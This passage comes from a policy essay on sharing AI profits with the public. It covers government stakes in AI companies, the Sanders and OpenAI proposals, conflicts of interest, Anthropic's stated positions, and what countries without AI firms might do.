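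*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) covers the 5% idea, and *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* (Gardels) covers the annual tax. If the public kept all the shares, the annual tax would take about 27 years to reach the 50% public ownership that Sanders wants immediately. That might be soon enough in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the public would own very little when it mattered.

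Sanders's bill would create a fund worth about $7 trillion and pay everyone in the country about $1,000 a year at first, according to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026). On the same assumptions, a 5% stake would pay about $100 a year. Neither payment could replace a wage at today's prices. The stakes would work more like insurance, because AI companies would probably be worth far more if AI had displaced most workers.

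The bill would also give the government voting rights and seats on company boards. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

Even a small stake gives the government a financial interest in the industry. As Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out, 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, so officials would gain from helping it grow. They might also hesitate to impose safety rules that would lower its share price.

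This may be partly why the companies are interested. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggests that Altman may want public goodwill, the president's favour or government contracts. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their trouble making a profit.

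OpenAI's April 2026 proposals included a Public Wealth Fund that would pay returns to every citizen, and higher taxes on capital gains and AI profits. OpenAI did not specify where the fund's money would come from. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticises OpenAI for combining such promises with requests for energy subsidies and lighter regulation that would help it expand.

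Anthropic also sells the technology whose effects it wants governments to manage. It says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but it names no tax rate and isn't yet ready to advocate specific policies for its highest tier. At about 10% unemployment, it would support rules that slow displacement if they applied to every company, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers. That condition is reasonable, and it protects Anthropic's market share. The companies' proposals may still be right, but their interests are a reason to let somebody else choose the thresholds and rates.

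### Countries that own little AI

Most countries have no leading AI company, so they can't give their citizens half of one. Growiec and colleagues show that if foreigners own the AI and machines a country uses, the profits go abroad. Inequality within the country may even fall, but only because the country is poorer. For its residents, the effect is the same as if autonomous AI systems kept the profits.

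Suppose a country spends 30 of every 100 units of its income on foreign AI. A tax on domestic capital wouldn't apply to that money. A 10% levy on AI companies' local sales would raise 3 units, and the companies couldn't avoid it by moving their data centres. But they might raise their prices and pass much of the levy on to local customers.

A country could instead buy foreign shares before they rise in value. If it invested 10% of a year's income, the shares rose twentyfold and its economy doubled, the holding would equal a full year's income at the new level. If the shares halved in value, it would lose 5% of a year's income. Rich countries could afford this, but few poor ones could. The UK's new AI venture fund is meant to support domestic start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, rather than to build a holding of this kind. It totals £500 million, or about £7 per resident.

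Poorer countries would depend more on transfers from abroad, such as donations under a Windfall Clause, and would need a way to deliver the money. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection. A country that built reliable identity and payment systems now could use them to send aid after a flood or a failed harvest, whether or not it ever received a share of AI profits.
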